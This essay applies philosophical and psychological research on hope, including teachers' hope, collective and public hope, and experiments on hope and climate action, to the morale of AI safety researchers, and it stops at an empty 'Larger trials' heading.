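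Teachers have more in common with AI safety researchers than citizens in general do. Both groups have special training and a common purpose, both may doubt that their work is succeeding, and other people make many of the decisions that determine whether it can. In 2011 Carrie Nolan and Stitzlein published an article on how teachers could have meaningful hope at a time of "high anxiety and low morale". They recommended a pragmatist hope that gets teachers to act thoughtfully and creatively in the present, which opens up possibilities nobody has yet imagined.

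Hytten (2011), in *Building and Sustaining Hope*, agreed with them that writers on education often make empty calls for hope and confuse it with wishful thinking. But she thought teachers needed two further habits, community building and political activism against unjust systems. In her view, teachers can sustain hope only if they act on both the individual and systemic levels.

Hytten's addition seems right, and it matters most when the cause of low morale is outside the classroom. A teacher with forty pupils can experiment with how she groups them, but she can't hire a second teacher. If she and her colleagues organise, they may persuade the district to hire one. Similarly, a safety researcher can redesign a failed experiment by herself. But if she is discouraged because companies are racing each other, better experiments won't address the cause, and she will need allies who can pressure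 companies or governments.

Some of teachers' discouragement has causes that better working conditions would not remove. In a 2010 essay (abstract reposted by the Horace Mann League, 2011), Julian Edgoose asked how teachers can hope when global crises cast doubt on the better future that schools implicitly promise their pupils.

### Freire on practice

The Brazilian educator Paulo Freire, known for teaching poor adults to read, tied hope to political struggle. In *Pedagogy of Hope* he argued that hope needs practice to become real. Ward and Lunnay quote his remark that "just to hope is to hope in vain" in *Is there a place for hope in the imagined future*. He also thought that his struggle would be "weak and wobbly" without hope.

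The practice Freire had in mind begins with people examining whatever holds them back. They have often come to see these barriers as natural, and Freire thought this belief suited those in power. He called the barriers limit situations, and learning to recognise and act on them critical consciousness. Ward and Lunnay apply this to public health. They point out that taxes on unhealthy products fall hardest on poor households and may reduce people's hope. They suggest that officials could instead restrict the companies, for instance by banning betting advertisements at community sports clubs.

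Freire's and Stitzlein's practices both involve inquiry followed by action, but Freire pays more attention to who benefits from the present arrangement. Stitzlein's students finish by presenting to legislators, who might well welcome their ideas, while Freire's students would have to expect opposition.

### Five ways of hoping

Darren Webb, who studies education at the University of Sheffield, thinks scholars are wrong to look for the one true definition of hope. In *Education and the Construction of Hope*, Webb (2018) distinguishes five ways of hoping, which differ in what people hope for and in what they feel and do. The table below gives imagined examples of people at a badly funded school.

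| Way of hoping | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Trusting that life makes sense and waiting steadily for a future one cannot picture | A pupil puts up with the school, sure that things will come right in the end |
| Critical | Longing for a world without present wrongs and protesting against their causes | A pupil feels that something is missing and marches against budget cuts, with no blueprint for a better school |
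| Sound | Choosing a realistic aim after weighing the evidence | A pupil applies for a course that her grades put within reach |
| Resolute | Believing that determination can achieve a personal goal, even against the evidence | A pupil with poor grades decides to become a surgeon and studies every evening |
| Transformative | Having confidence that people can remake society by acting together | Pupils, parents and teachers set out to replace the whole school system with one they run in common |

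In *Hope and the Utopian Impulse*, Webb (2024) uses the same classification to analyse Occupy Wall Street, the 2011 protest movement against economic inequality. He argues that different ways of hoping go with different attitudes to utopia, and that hope does not always involve a utopian outlook.

Stitzlein's hope doesn't fit neatly into any one row. Her feasible goals belong to sound hope, but she also teaches dissent, which is closer to critical hope. Pettit's substantial hope resembles resolute hope, except that the person hoping can admit the odds are poor. The classification is most useful as a warning that two people who both praise hope may be recommending opposite things. For example, someone who favors patient hope would want the pupil to put up with the school, while someone who favors critical hope would want her to protest.

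### Teaching the habit without the good odds

Stitzlein rejects the idea that teachers should encourage hope by telling pupils that things will probably turn out well. She calls optimism passive. In the Kappan essay, she says that people who hope also work out what they can reasonably expect, given their circumstances and how those came about.

Stitzlein does think that people need some belief in the power of effort, and she supports this view with history. Joldersma (2021), in *Echoes of the Coming Kingdom of God on Earth in America*, quotes her as writing that the United States has become "more just and freer over time", despite significant exceptions. Joldersma sees in this an old Protestant doctrine that Christians would prepare the world for Christ's return by gradually improving it, with America as the chosen place. Stitzlein partly answers him in her 2022 article. She agrees that pragmatist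 hope shouldn't be limited to visions of American exceptionalism, and she wants stories that cross borders. She still says that history contains significant evidence that people can make things better.

A belief with religious origins can still be true. A more serious problem is which parts of history pupils study. According to Templeton Ideas, pragmatist hopers learn from movements that brought about positive change, such as the civil rights movement. Anyone who studies only successful movements will overestimate how often movements succeed. Pupils would get a better sense of the odds if they also studied brave, well-organised movements that failed.

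People can hope without a story of progress. Sheehey (2019) offers a tragic reading of pragmatist hope and names Eddie Glaude and Melvin Rogers as scholars whose accounts of Dewey are sympathetic to such a reading. In *The Politics of Hope*, Suarez, Chalfin-Jacobs and colleagues describe a one-month course at Middlebury College that took a similar approach. Dan Suarez asked his students to stay with the painful feelings of studying planetary crisis and then to answer the question "How should we hope?", for which a bleak answer was acceptable.

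It seems, then, that people can learn the habit without an optimistic forecast. Suppose a researcher has a p(doom) of 90 percent and thinks her field's work could bring it down to 88. That belief is enough to make her a meliorist, though she has to keep checking whether the work is having that effect. Gert Biesta, whom Stitzlein quotes with approval, says the most important question for a teacher to ask about pupils' hopes is whether they are compatible with other people's, and that realism matters less. That may be good advice for a classroom, but people trying to prevent a catastrophe also have to ask whether their hopes are realistic, because a plan that suits everybody can still fail.

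### Who gets the blame

Stitzlein criticizes grit for making children responsible for overcoming conditions they didn't create, and Webb criticizes lessons in hope for much the same reason. British education ministers have repeatedly promised to give hope to poor children, and in a 2011 plan the government told young people to make their goals "ambitious and pragmatic". Webb reads this as teaching resolute and sound hope at once, with patient hope to help pupils bear the result. The goals are private, mostly qualifications and jobs. A child who is restless and angry about her situation, as critical hopers are, then appears to have something wrong with her that needs treatment.

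Webb's case rests mainly on speeches, policy documents and other critics. He says that detailed research inside schools is lacking, so he has not shown that pupils who take these lessons come to blame themselves. But he is right that a lesson can't fix a shortage of jobs, and that it is cheaper for a government to offer the lesson than to fix the shortage.

Stitzlein has partly accepted the criticism as it applies to her. She told Young that her background may have limited her view of the despair that comes from long-standing racism. She also said she needed to think more about the recommendation of some scholars of colour to withdraw from the kind of politics she describes and build protected communities instead. In 2022 she added a warning from the philosopher Winston Thompson that politicians can use hope to distract people from injustice. *Discerning Hope* (Birch, 2020), an article on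 a philosophy workshop for children, recalls a related complaint from Greta Thunberg, who was frustrated by adults' empty promises about the climate and told them she did not want their hope.

Chelsea Watego, an Indigenous Australian scholar whom Ward and Lunnay quote, rejects hope altogether. She compares it to holding one's breath underwater, which keeps the water out but supplies no oxygen and eventually kills. Ward and Lunnay, drawing on Freire, reply that hope can work if people use it to change the conditions that make them hopeless. This answers the charge that hope is mere endurance, but it doesn't help people who have fought those conditions for years without result, and Watego could fairly say that they are the people she means.

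The same mistake could happen in AI safety. Suppose a researcher is discouraged because she thinks her company has no adequate plan for controlling the systems it is building. If her manager responds with a workshop on staying hopeful, he is treating her judgement about the company as a problem with her mood. Under Stitzlein's method, he would first ask whether she is right.

### When time is short

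Stitzlein wrote for citizens of a democracy that she hopes to revive and pass on. Children learn the habits of hope at school and can use them throughout their lives. Some people in AI safety expect the decisive events to happen within a few years, when most of today's schoolchildren will still be too young to help.

A short horizon also makes the method harder to use, because learning from attempts takes time. If a project needs six months to produce a result, forty years allow 80 attempts in a row, while three years allow only six. A community can run many projects at once, but then it has fewer chances to use what it learns from one project to design the next.

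Much of the account holds despite this objection. Ends-in-view are close by definition, and Stitzlein criticises grit partly for focusing too far ahead. A group can aim to finish a safety test or get one law passed this year, whatever it expects to happen in ten years. Adults also don't need years of schooling to pick up the habit. The Middlebury course lasted a month, and colleagues who see each other every day, or meet through the field's training programmes, get more practice than most pupils.

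A team can meet every one of its near-term goals while the larger danger grows. People with decades ahead have time to notice this and change course, but people with only three years may not. They need to ask early whether reaching the near-term goal would make any difference to the long-term one.

The pandemic is the closest thing in Stitzlein's work to an emergency with a deadline, and by her account it went badly. Americans faced a common threat with millions of lives at stake, but could not agree about masks, lockdowns or vaccines. She attributes much of this to isolation and partisan division. A sceptic could say that habits of patient discussion don't hold up when people are frightened. On either view, a community that expects an emergency would do better to practise these habits beforehand than to start learning them during it.

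In *Radical hope and anti-anti-utopianism in the post-apocalyptic academy*, Webb (2025) considers what hope could be once a way of life has ended. He starts from the philosopher Jonathan Lear's book about Plenty Coups, the last great chief of the Crow. War and hunting had given the Crow's lives meaning, but by the 1880s they lived on a reservation, where they could no longer go to war and could hardly hunt. Plenty Coups trusted that something good would come, though nobody could yet say what. Lear calls this radical hope, because the person hoping lacks the concepts to describe what they hope for.

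Webb thinks radical hope may have some use in universities, which in his view have lost their sense of purpose. But he warns that it can be hard to distinguish from wishful thinking, mere endurance, or collaboration. Plenty Coups made a treaty with the American government and joined it in fighting the Sioux, and the Sioux leader Sitting Bull considered him a collaborator.

Someone who expects AI to end familiar kinds of work and status, but to leave people alive, could have radical hope. Someone who expects extinction could not, since the Crow had to survive to find out what the new good would be. Sitting Bull's accusation has a closer parallel in AI safety. A researcher may join an AI company because she believes powerful AI is coming anyway and hopes to make it safer from the inside. A friend who campaigns for a pause may think the researcher has given in.

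## What makes a hope collective

Pupils in a class can learn the habit of hope together while each hopes for something different. Even if they all hope for the same thing, the hope may not belong to them as a group. Philosophers and political theorists disagree about what else a collective hope requires. Some point to a feeling that spreads among the members, and others to mutual support or joint work.

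### Happiness and justice

Almost everyone hopes to be happy. Stockdale (2021), in *Hope, Solidarity, and Justice*, thinks it would be odd to call this a collective hope, because no group has formed to pursue anyone's happiness. She contrasts it with the hope for gender justice in the Me Too movement against sexual violence. That hope seems to belong to the movement as well as to its members.

The contrast is a little too easy, since people who hope for happiness mostly hope for their own. Stockdale gives a better example in a footnote. In 2020 almost everyone in the world hoped for the same event, a COVID-19 vaccine, but most of them were doing nothing together to bring it about, so their hope was only minimally shared. Stockdale adds that this kind of hope can still be powerful. It can motivate the people who are able to work on a vaccine and help others get through a bad year.

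Stockdale thinks hope involves more than wanting an outcome and believing it possible. The hoper also sees the possibility in a favourable light, much as an angry person sees an act as wrong. On her account, a hope becomes collective when it meets three conditions:

1. At least some other people share the hope.
2. Activity in a collective action setting causes or strengthens the favourable view of the possibility, and the hopeful feelings that go with it.
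3. Members express their hope to one another, and this produces an emotional atmosphere of hope that extends across the group.

Suppose a woman joins a march for women's rights because she is angry, with very little hope that it will achieve anything. She hears a speech, sees the people around her nodding and cheering, and starts to think they might win. Her own cheering then encourages the people next to her. Stockdale compares this to a funeral, where the music and other people's tears affect how each mourner grieves. Stockdale says the marcher's sense that "I am hoping" turns into a sense that "we are hoping together".

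Her evidence includes the testimony of Rita Wong, a Canadian writer who joined the Healing Walk in Alberta's tar sands, where she and the other walkers carried people's prayers for the healing of the land. Wong said that on her own she would have "shrunk down into despair". On the walk she still felt sick at what she saw, but the other walkers' efforts made her quietly hopeful. This is one person's recollection, and it is better evidence for the claim that company can strengthen hope than for the claim about a group atmosphere.

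Members of a group don't have to feel exactly the same thing to hope collectively. An Indigenous woman's speech at a rally may affect Indigenous and white listeners differently, and Stockdale still counts them as hoping together. She admits that this difference makes their hope collective in a weaker sense. But she suspects that anyone who insists on identical feelings will end up denying that collective emotions exist.

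Stockdale offers these conditions for the hope that arises in movements for justice, and she allows that there are other forms. One of her examples is a team of doctors, nurses and social workers caring for a patient in a psychiatric hospital. They share a goal and might well hope collectively for the patient to recover, even though they wouldn't be expected to hold rallies as a movement might.

### Committing to an end and committing to a feeling

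The philosopher Margaret Gilbert explains collective emotion through joint commitment, which people make together and no member can cancel alone. As León and Zahavi explain in *How we feel*, she holds that excitement is collective exactly when the people involved are jointly committed to being excited "as a body". In her example, a group of friends are jointly committed to being excited that Stella has won a prize. If one of them, Alice, angrily asks why Stella had to win another, the others have the standing to rebuke her. On this view, collective excitement depends on how the friends behave in public, and none of them needs to feel excited.

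Stockdale borrows Gilbert's idea that members of a movement jointly commit to an end, such as gender justice, but she rejects the idea that they jointly commit to an emotion. She thinks committing to an emotion would require them to endorse it too strongly. A protester may commit to stopping a pipeline without committing to be hopeful about it, and then get swept up in the crowd's hope. Stockdale even thinks someone can share in a collective hope this way without hoping as an individual.

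León and Zahavi raise a different objection, that Gilbert's view seems to exclude babies, who can hardly have the concept of a joint commitment. Babies of two or three months exchange smiles with their caregivers. In a well-known experiment, the adult suddenly stops responding and keeps a blank face. The baby smiles and gestures to win the adult back, and looks away in distress when that fails. Some researchers describe the exchanges before the adult stops responding as shared emotion. A defender of Gilbert could reply that these exchanges are not collective emotions in her sense, but then her account would cover less than it seemed to.

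Stockdale's view also suits a group whose job is to find things out. Members of a research team who had committed to being hopeful could rebuke a colleague for sounding gloomy about a bad result. If they have committed only to the goal, she breaks no agreement by being gloomy, and her commitment to the goal gives her a good reason to report the result.

### Hoping with other people's help

In *The Art of Good Hope*, McGeer (2004) focuses more on how people keep one another hoping over months and years than on a crowd's mood, which may not last beyond the evening. She treats hoping well as a skill and takes her examples from George Eliot's novel *Middlemarch*.

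People with what McGeer calls wishful hope rely on luck or other people to bring about what they want. Fred Vincy, for example, runs up debts because he expects to inherit his uncle's property, and when he can't pay, the family of the friend who guaranteed his loan loses its savings.

The banker Nicholas Bulstrode has wilful hope. He believes God has chosen him for great work, and he conceals the whereabouts of a rich widow's daughter to get the widow's fortune. Wilful hopers plan carefully and work hard, but their self-worth depends on success, so they use other people and deceive themselves about why. Fred and Bulstrode both come close to despair when their hopes fail, Fred because he has never learned to work towards anything, and Bulstrode because he has lost the only thing that gave his life a purpose.

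McGeer recommends responsive hope, which takes account of real obstacles and of what other people hope for. In George Eliot's *Middlemarch*, the doctor Tertius Lydgate's plans for a new hospital give Dorothea Brooke something to hope for when her marriage has left her with very little. Later, when the town suspects Lydgate of taking a bribe to keep quiet about a death, Dorothea tells him that she believes in him and asks to hear what happened, and he begins to recover his confidence.

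McGeer calls this kind of help peer scaffolding. Parents scaffold a child's hopes by treating her first clumsy efforts as if she already knew what she was doing. Adults can already direct their own lives, so a friend helps by strengthening their confidence without taking over. This can include telling someone her plan is bad or questioning whether her goal is worth having.

McGeer says that belonging to such a community may not make people more likely to realise certain specific hopes, but that it makes them less likely to slide from disappointment into lasting despair. This is plausible, but a novel is weak evidence for it, since Eliot decided how her characters would respond to support.

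People can support one another in this way while hoping for different things, so McGeer does not count such support as collective hope, which requires people to act together towards a common end. She expects collective hope to arise more easily among people who already take an interest in one another's hopes, because they will discover hopes they share, discuss whether these are worth having, and be used to choosing a new target together when an effort fails.

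### Hoping alongside others and hoping with them

Harvey Milk won a seat on San Francisco's Board of Supervisors in 1977, becoming the first openly gay man elected to office in California. His best-known campaign speech was about hope, and *The Political Work and Experience of Hoping with Others* (Lacelle-Webster, 2024) finds two kinds of hope in it.

Milk describes people who lit candles on Castro Street at a time of anti-gay campaigns and the killing of a gay man in the city. They stood in silence, reaching for "some symbolic thing that would give them hope". Lacelle-Webster calls this hoping alongside others. The people on the street had company, but each was looking for a hope they could in theory have found alone.

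In another passage, Milk tells his listeners that they have to give young gay people hope, including hope for "a better place to come to" if life at home becomes unbearable. Lacelle-Webster calls this hoping with others. Such a place exists only if an organised community creates it, so nobody could have this hope without the community.

His example is slightly awkward, because the young people Milk mentions seem to receive hope from their elders. They would be hoping with others in the full sense once they arrived in San Francisco and joined in.

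Lacelle-Webster draws on the political theorist Hannah Arendt to explain what hoping with others requires. Arendt distrusted hope in politics because it tempts people to retreat from the world they share into an imaginary one, but he thinks her account of political action shows how people can hope without retreating. When people act together, nobody can be sure what the others will do or how things will end. They need public places where they can meet and work out, from their different points of view, what they are aiming for. They also need to promise one another how they will act so that they can make plans that depend on one another, and they can renegotiate those promises when circumstances change.

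Stockdale might classify the candlelit crowd differently. Hundreds of people standing together in silence could easily affect one another's feelings, and if they left more hopeful than they came, the vigil might meet all three of her conditions. Lacelle-Webster would still not call their hope collective, because they had not worked out a common future or promised one another anything.

### After a failed project

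Suppose eight AI safety researchers have spent two years on a method for detecting when an AI model is lying. They try it on a newer model, and it does no better than guessing. All eight still want a reliable method and believe one is possible, so they have at least a minimally shared hope.

On Stockdale's account, whether their hope is collective depends on whether it develops through their interactions. It could become collective if, at the next meeting, someone noticed a pattern in the failures, a colleague got interested, and by the end of the afternoon all eight were more hopeful than any of them had been that morning. If they each went home and cheered up separately, their hope would remain minimally shared.

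When a team's method fails, McGeer would want to know how the members treat the result and one another. They would be hoping wishfully if they assumed that some future AI system would solve the problem for them. A leader whose reputation rests on the method might hope wilfully and leave the worst test out of the paper. In a responsive team, the members would ask what the failure rules out, and someone would help a discouraged junior colleague see which of her ideas had survived it. She might then decide to work on something else, which McGeer could count as a success even though the team would lose a member.

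Lacelle-Webster's main concern is whether the eight can decide together what to aim for now, because their old promises concerned a method that doesn't work. They might agree that two people will repeat the test while the others spend three months on an alternative, and that they will all meet in March to decide whether to go on.

A team can have any one of these things without the others. An exciting afternoon may lead to nothing if nobody agrees to do any work afterwards. A team can also keep all its promises without enthusiasm. For research that takes years, support and promises probably matter more than atmosphere because they outlast the excitement. Stockdale recognises this difficulty and asks which hopes people should try to sustain after the crowd has dispersed.

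### Public hope and AIDS medicines

The eight researchers worked out their hope for themselves, but people often get their hopes from leaders. *Trading in Public Hope* (Drahos, 2004) divides hope into private, collective and public. Private hope belongs to an individual, while public hope is hope that political actors invoke in relation to some goal for society. *Collective Hope*, Braithwaite's introduction in the same journal issue, describes collective hope as hope that a group shares genuinely and critically. It describes public hope at its worst as superficial hope that spin doctors peddle and the public accepts without question.

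Public and collective hope can overlap. Milk was a politician giving a campaign speech, so the hope he invoked was public, but he also asked his listeners to organise and act on it themselves.

Drahos argues that public hope is the most dangerous kind. His example is the trade negotiations between the United States and developing countries over patents on AIDS medicines, which took place amid hopes for free trade. The agreements that came out of such talks also protected intellectual property, while poor people with AIDS struggled to get the antiretroviral drugs that could keep them alive. As Braithwaite summarizes it, people misjudged how to get what they hoped for.

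Later in the dispute, in 2001, the members of the World Trade Organization met in Doha and declared that public health took priority over private intellectual property. Public health campaigners welcomed this as an important achievement. But the members then failed to agree on how countries that make no medicines of their own could get cheap generic ones from abroad, and T'Hoen (2003) thought this might show that the official optimism at Doha had been premature. The members reached an agreement on such exports in August 2003, almost two years after the declaration.

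Drahos gives two main reasons for his warning. First, political actors can use hope to win emotional support from people who don't understand their agenda well, and the agenda may eventually destroy the institutions on which those people's private and collective hopes depend. A family's hope that a sick parent will live, for example, depends on a clinic that can afford the drugs. Second, public hope can be secret, and then it drives policies that the public notices only when it is too late. Braithwaite adds that people in power can use hope as a sedative to delay demands for change.

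One case can't show that public hope is always the worst kind. Braithwaite points out that individual hopes are no more certain to turn out well than collective ones. Still, Drahos is right to worry about scale. Fred Vincy's hopefulness cost one family its savings, but a government that hopes badly can affect the medical care of millions.

Drahos proposes four principles for making public hope more likely to do good, rather than concluding that people should give up on it. As Braithwaite describes his plan, people should examine a public hope critically, compare it with the alternatives and research it seriously. Sceptics and supporters should both help to develop it, and should do so openly. Courville and Piper reach a similarly mixed verdict in *Harnessing Hope Through NGO Activism*, a study of campaigns for fair trade and migrant workers' rights. They find that powerful groups can hijack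 hope, but that marginalised groups can use it to find a collective voice.

### How a member can tell

A hope may feel the same to a group's members whether they formed it or a leader gave it to them. Clifford Shearing and Michael Kempa, whose work Braithwaite summarises, faced this problem when they studied the museum on Robben Island, where South Africa's apartheid government had imprisoned Nelson Mandela. They wanted to know whether the museum was peddling public hope or helping South Africans to form a collective one. They thought society shapes every hope, so they couldn't tell from a hope's origin whether it was authentic. They looked instead at whether people could contest it.

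Shearing and Kempa asked whether the hope fitted values South Africans already held, such as *ubuntu*, an ideal of shared humanity. They also asked whether people with first-hand knowledge could speak, and found that guides who had lived on the island with Mandela told their own stories without a script from the curators. Finally, they asked whether visitors were free to disagree and to respond to other views.

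A member of any group can adapt these checks by asking whether she and her colleagues had any say in what the group hopes for, whether people with bad news can speak openly, and whether she could reject the hope and still belong. Braithwaite's own principles also suggest asking whether the person offering the hope gives reasons for it, and whether members can do anything about it except wait. The test only shows whose hope it is, so a hope that passes may still be foolish. A group can freely choose to hope for something it has almost no chance of getting.

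Suppose the head of an AI company says that AI will soon cure most diseases and make everybody richer. Nearly everyone values these things, but the public had no say in the company's plans and most listeners can do little except wait, so for them this is public hope. The company's staff may be in a better position if they can criticise the plan and sometimes change it. Dario Amodei's public estimate of the chance of catastrophe lets listeners weigh the promised benefits against a risk, but it doesn't give them a say in whether to take that risk.

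The medicines case shows that people who accept a hope may also be accepting an agenda, even if the executive is sincere and the cures come. A safety researcher who shares the hope for cures can ask what else the executive wants her to support, such as building AI systems faster or regulating them less.

Sometimes it may be best to stop repeating a public hope. *The political value of letting hopes die* (2024) discusses solar geoengineering, a controversial proposal for limiting climate change. Some scientists and governance scholars want a moratorium on it and argue that hope for a successful global scheme has no place in a just climate policy. A safety researcher might similarly hope in private that future AI systems will solve the alignment problem, but not tell politicians, who might then decide that nobody else needs to work on it.

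Rejecting a leader's hopeful message is different from deciding that the leader can never deserve trust. Braithwaite surveyed 2,040 Australians about their tax authority and found that willingness to cooperate was associated with trust in the authority and hopes for a better one. Some people had withdrawn from the system altogether and thought the authority could never prove itself trustworthy. The survey doesn't show whether distrust made them withdraw. But it suggests that someone who distrusts an AI company could usefully ask whether anything the company might do would change her mind.

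### Whether groups can feel

Many people will find the idea of a collective emotion suspicious, because a group has no body or brain of its own to feel with. Connor (2013), in *Collective Emotions*, argues there is no such thing. He accepts that feelings spread, and people laugh more at a comedian when everyone around them is laughing. But he thinks the result is just many individual feelings.

In other cases, Connor says, an observer attributes an emotion to a group. During a financial panic, many investors may sell their shares calmly and for sensible reasons. The market then looks panicky, although perhaps no one in it is panicking. Connor thinks every supposed collective emotion is either a sum of individual feelings or an attribution like this one.

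Connor supports this by observing that a hospital trust may announce that it is "disappointed" by a critical report, but nobody would believe that it felt nostalgic or mischievous. He also thinks that a group, unlike a person, can't fail to feel an emotion it ought to feel, such as shame, because it exists as a subject of emotion only in so far as somebody attributes the emotion to it.

*Shared Emotions and Collective Affective* describes how the philosopher Hans Bernhard Schmid separated three claims behind the intuition that only individuals feel: every feeling is part of some individual's experience, individuals have access only to their own feelings, and feeling is tied to an individual's body. Matthew Baddorf starts from a similar point but goes further, arguing that groups are not conscious and therefore have no minds, so they can't be accountable for what they do.

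In *Genuinely collective emotions*, Huebner accepts that many claims about group emotion are doubtful, but argues that some groups process information in a complex and integrated enough way to have emotional states of their own. Even if he is right about some tightly organised groups, the argument would be hard to extend to AI safety communities, whose members work for rival companies, universities and campaigns and often don't know one another.

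Stockdale replies without assuming that groups have minds. She agrees that individuals are the ones who feel hope, but she thinks that hoping as part of a "we" feels different from hoping alone, and that a list of individual hopes leaves this out. Connor could accept most of this, since he already grants that being with others changes how people feel. He and Stockdale disagree less than they seem to, mainly over whether the resulting hope belongs to the group.

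Cobb and Green (2017), in *The Theological Virtue of Hope as a Social Virtue*, offer a better reason to say that it does. They imagine a couple, married for forty years, who tell stories about their life more accurately together than either can alone, because each prompts and corrects the other. The story they tell is more than two separate memories added together, even though no third mind is involved. Cobb and Green think hope can work in a similar way. After an afternoon's discussion, the eight researchers might see a way forward that none of them would have found alone, and it would be natural to say the resulting hope belongs to them together.

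The objection also applies only to hope as a feeling. Minimal hope consists of a desire and a belief, and for Stitzlein hope is something people do. Connor finds it much easier to understand how a group can deliberate than how it can feel. His argument is a problem for claims about an atmosphere that belongs to a whole movement. It barely affects Lacelle-Webster's account, because people can make plans and promises together even if each of them has only her own feelings.

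Connor's distinction is useful to anyone who reads that the AI safety community has lost hope. The writer may have asked many members and found most of them discouraged. Or the writer may have inferred despair from a series of resignations, in which case the people who resigned, like the calm investors, could each have had a sensible reason for leaving without being in despair.

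## Whether shared hope keeps people acting together

Hope can be pleasant without being useful. In their research review *Hope: The experience and functions of a seemingly-positive group-based emotion*, the psychologists Cohen-Chen and Pliskin (2024) therefore rate an emotion separately on how it feels and on what it leads people to do. A hope might comfort the members of a movement and also keep them from acting.

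Cohen-Chen and Pliskin call a hope group-based if a person feels it on behalf of a group she belongs to. Such a hope needn't be collective in Stockdale's or Lacelle-Webster's sense, because she could have it without ever meeting another member. In most of the experiments, strangers read a short text and then answer questions about what they would be willing to do. These studies are better evidence of what makes individuals want to join in than of what keeps a group together once they have.

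### Experiments in which hope helped

*Feeling hopeful inspires support for social change* (Greenaway, Cichocka and colleagues, 2016) is among the most cited evidence that hope motivates people. In surveys of 274, 165 and 100 people, those who were more hopeful gave more support to social change. The link held when the researchers took other emotions into account, and good mood didn't explain it. In an experiment with 58 people in the United States, the researchers had one group think about something hopeful in their own lives and made a comparison group feel happy instead. The hopeful group then gave more support to change in relations between Native Americans and other Americans.

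The experiment is more informative than the surveys, since people who support a cause may be hopeful about it for many reasons. But it had only 58 participants. If half were in each group, it had a good chance of detecting an effect only if the effect was large, about three quarters of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people typically differ from the average). It also measured support for change, which participants could express without doing or giving up anything.

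Earlier research had found that people are readier to protest if they believe in group efficacy, their group's ability to bring about change by acting together. Smadar Cohen-Chen and Martijn van Zomeren asked whether this effect depends on hope. Science Trends' *The Role Of Hope In Promoting Participation In Collective Action*, a first-person account of the work, describes three experiments. In the first, 103 Israelis read a text that either strengthened or weakened their belief that people like them could bring about change in the conflict with the Palestinians. The psychologists chose this conflict because hope for peace was low. The text did not affect participants' willingness to act.

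The second experiment was about the privatisation of Britain's National Health Service. Cohen-Chen and van Zomeren told some of the 196 participants that it could be reversed and others that it could not. They also told some that the British public had the power to bring about change and others that it did not. The third experiment used the same design with 249 liberal Americans on gun control, soon after the Las Vegas mass shooting of October 2017. In both experiments, hearing that the public was powerful made people more willing to act only if they had also heard that change was possible.

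The experiments support the usual conclusion that a movement needs hope before anything else can motivate its members, but they show only that it needs a minimal amount. Participants who accepted that nothing could reverse a policy had no reason to care how powerful the public was, so a text about the public's power would not be expected to motivate them. A safety researcher with a p(doom) of 90 percent already has that minimal hope, and the results don't show that she would work harder if her figure were 50 percent.

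### Hopeful messages that changed nothing

The same two psychologists soon had a less encouraging result. *Is hope good for motivating collective action* (van Zomeren, Pauls and Cohen-Chen, 2019) reports three experiments on climate change with 1,020 Americans in all. In the first, some participants read that meeting the 2 °C warming target was possible, and others that it was nearly impossible. Across the three experiments, the encouraging message made people more hopeful but no more willing to join a protest. It didn't affect their anger or their sense of belonging to a group either.

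Van Zomeren concluded that hope helped people cope with their feelings about climate change, but not with climate change itself. In *Does it help to hope (in the context of climate change)?*, published in Mindwise, he calls hope "overrated" and recommends that campaigns put more effort into empowering people to act together.

The results of the first experiment, which had 288 participants, suggest a more cautious reading. On a six-point scale, average hope was 4.43 among people who read the encouraging text and 4.16 among the rest, a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation. Hope and willingness to act were only weakly correlated, at 0.19, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Even if hope caused all of that correlation, such a small rise in hope would increase willingness by only about 0.05 of a standard deviation, which an experiment of that size was very unlikely to detect. The study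 is therefore good evidence that an encouraging paragraph won't mobilize many people, but weaker evidence that hope itself has no effect.

Other hopeful messages seem to do harm. In *A cautionary note about messages of hope*, Hornsey and Fielding (2016) gave 431 people an optimistic, pessimistic or neutral message about progress in cutting carbon emissions. The optimistic message left people less worried about the risk and less motivated to act than the pessimistic one did. They had also surveyed 574 people and found that motivation to act was much more closely related to negative emotions than to hope.

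But their message gave people a reason for optimism, which is different from hope against the odds. A reader who learns that emissions have stopped growing may sensibly conclude that her help is needed less. A comparable message about AI would be that the latest models behave better than expected. If that is true, people should hear it, and some may well relax.

*Hopium or empowering hope?* (2023) is a meta-analysis that pools 46 studies of hope and climate engagement, which ranges from signing up to learn more to supporting a carbon tax. In the 24 studies with an experiment, attempts to raise hope increased engagement by an average of 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. A single experiment would need nearly 2,500 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting an effect that small, so it isn't surprising that small experiments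 disagree.

The most common kind of message, which described how society could deal with climate change, had an average effect of 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. Messages that raised hope more also tended to raise engagement more, but this relationship disappeared when the analysts excluded one unusual study. Some of the successful messages may therefore have worked for reasons unrelated to hope.

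Two longer programmes, a training course and a computer simulation, did much better, with an average effect of 0.49. This fits Stitzlein's view that people learn to hope by practising, but there are only two studies. They also appear to be the two in the meta-analysis that had no control group and just compared people before and after. People who sign up for a course on climate change might be more engaged by the end of it, whether or not it made them more hopeful.

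### What people are hoping for

These averages also mix different kinds of hope. According to *Hopium or empowering hope?*, people who felt hopeful about taking action themselves, alone or with others, tended to be more engaged, with a correlation of 0.40. The correlation was only 0.13 for hope about climate change in general. People whose hope rested on the belief that climate change isn't a serious problem were less engaged, with a correlation of −0.40. A survey that only asks how hopeful people are would give the same score to a campaigner and someone who thinks campaigning is unnecessary.

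Geiger, Swim and Gasper found a similar pattern among almost 5,000 visitors to American zoos and aquariums. They asked how hopeful, anxious, helpless and bored people felt when they thought about working with others on climate change. Of the four feelings, hope best predicted whether visitors intended to do things like influence their friends or political leaders.

This kind of hope probably leads people to take part, and taking part probably makes them more hopeful. *Hope and climate-change engagement from a psychological perspective* (2023) argues that collective action can itself produce constructive hope, and the marcher in Stockdale's example arrived angry and became hopeful in the crowd. People who already take part also have more reason to feel hopeful about it, so a link between hope and participation is not enough to show that groups should encourage this kind of hope.

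A hope that seems to support a cause can also make people less motivated to act for it. Cohen-Chen and Pliskin describe a 2019 study by Hasan-Aslih and colleagues of Palestinian citizens of Israel and Black Americans. Hope for harmonious relations with the more powerful group, Jewish Israelis or white Americans, lowered people's motivation to act together for equality, while hope for equal relations neither raised nor lowered it.

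Earlier experiments by Tamar Saguy and colleagues suggest why. When the researchers stressed what a disadvantaged group had in common with an advantaged one, members of the disadvantaged group expected fairer treatment and were less inclined to press for change, but the advantaged group did not treat them any more fairly.

Some AI safety researchers, though not an oppressed minority, depend on the goodwill of companies they want to change. A researcher who hopes that a company's safety team and its leaders will get along may be slower to object to a rushed release than one who hopes the release will be safe, though both would probably say they were hopeful about the company.

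### Larger trials

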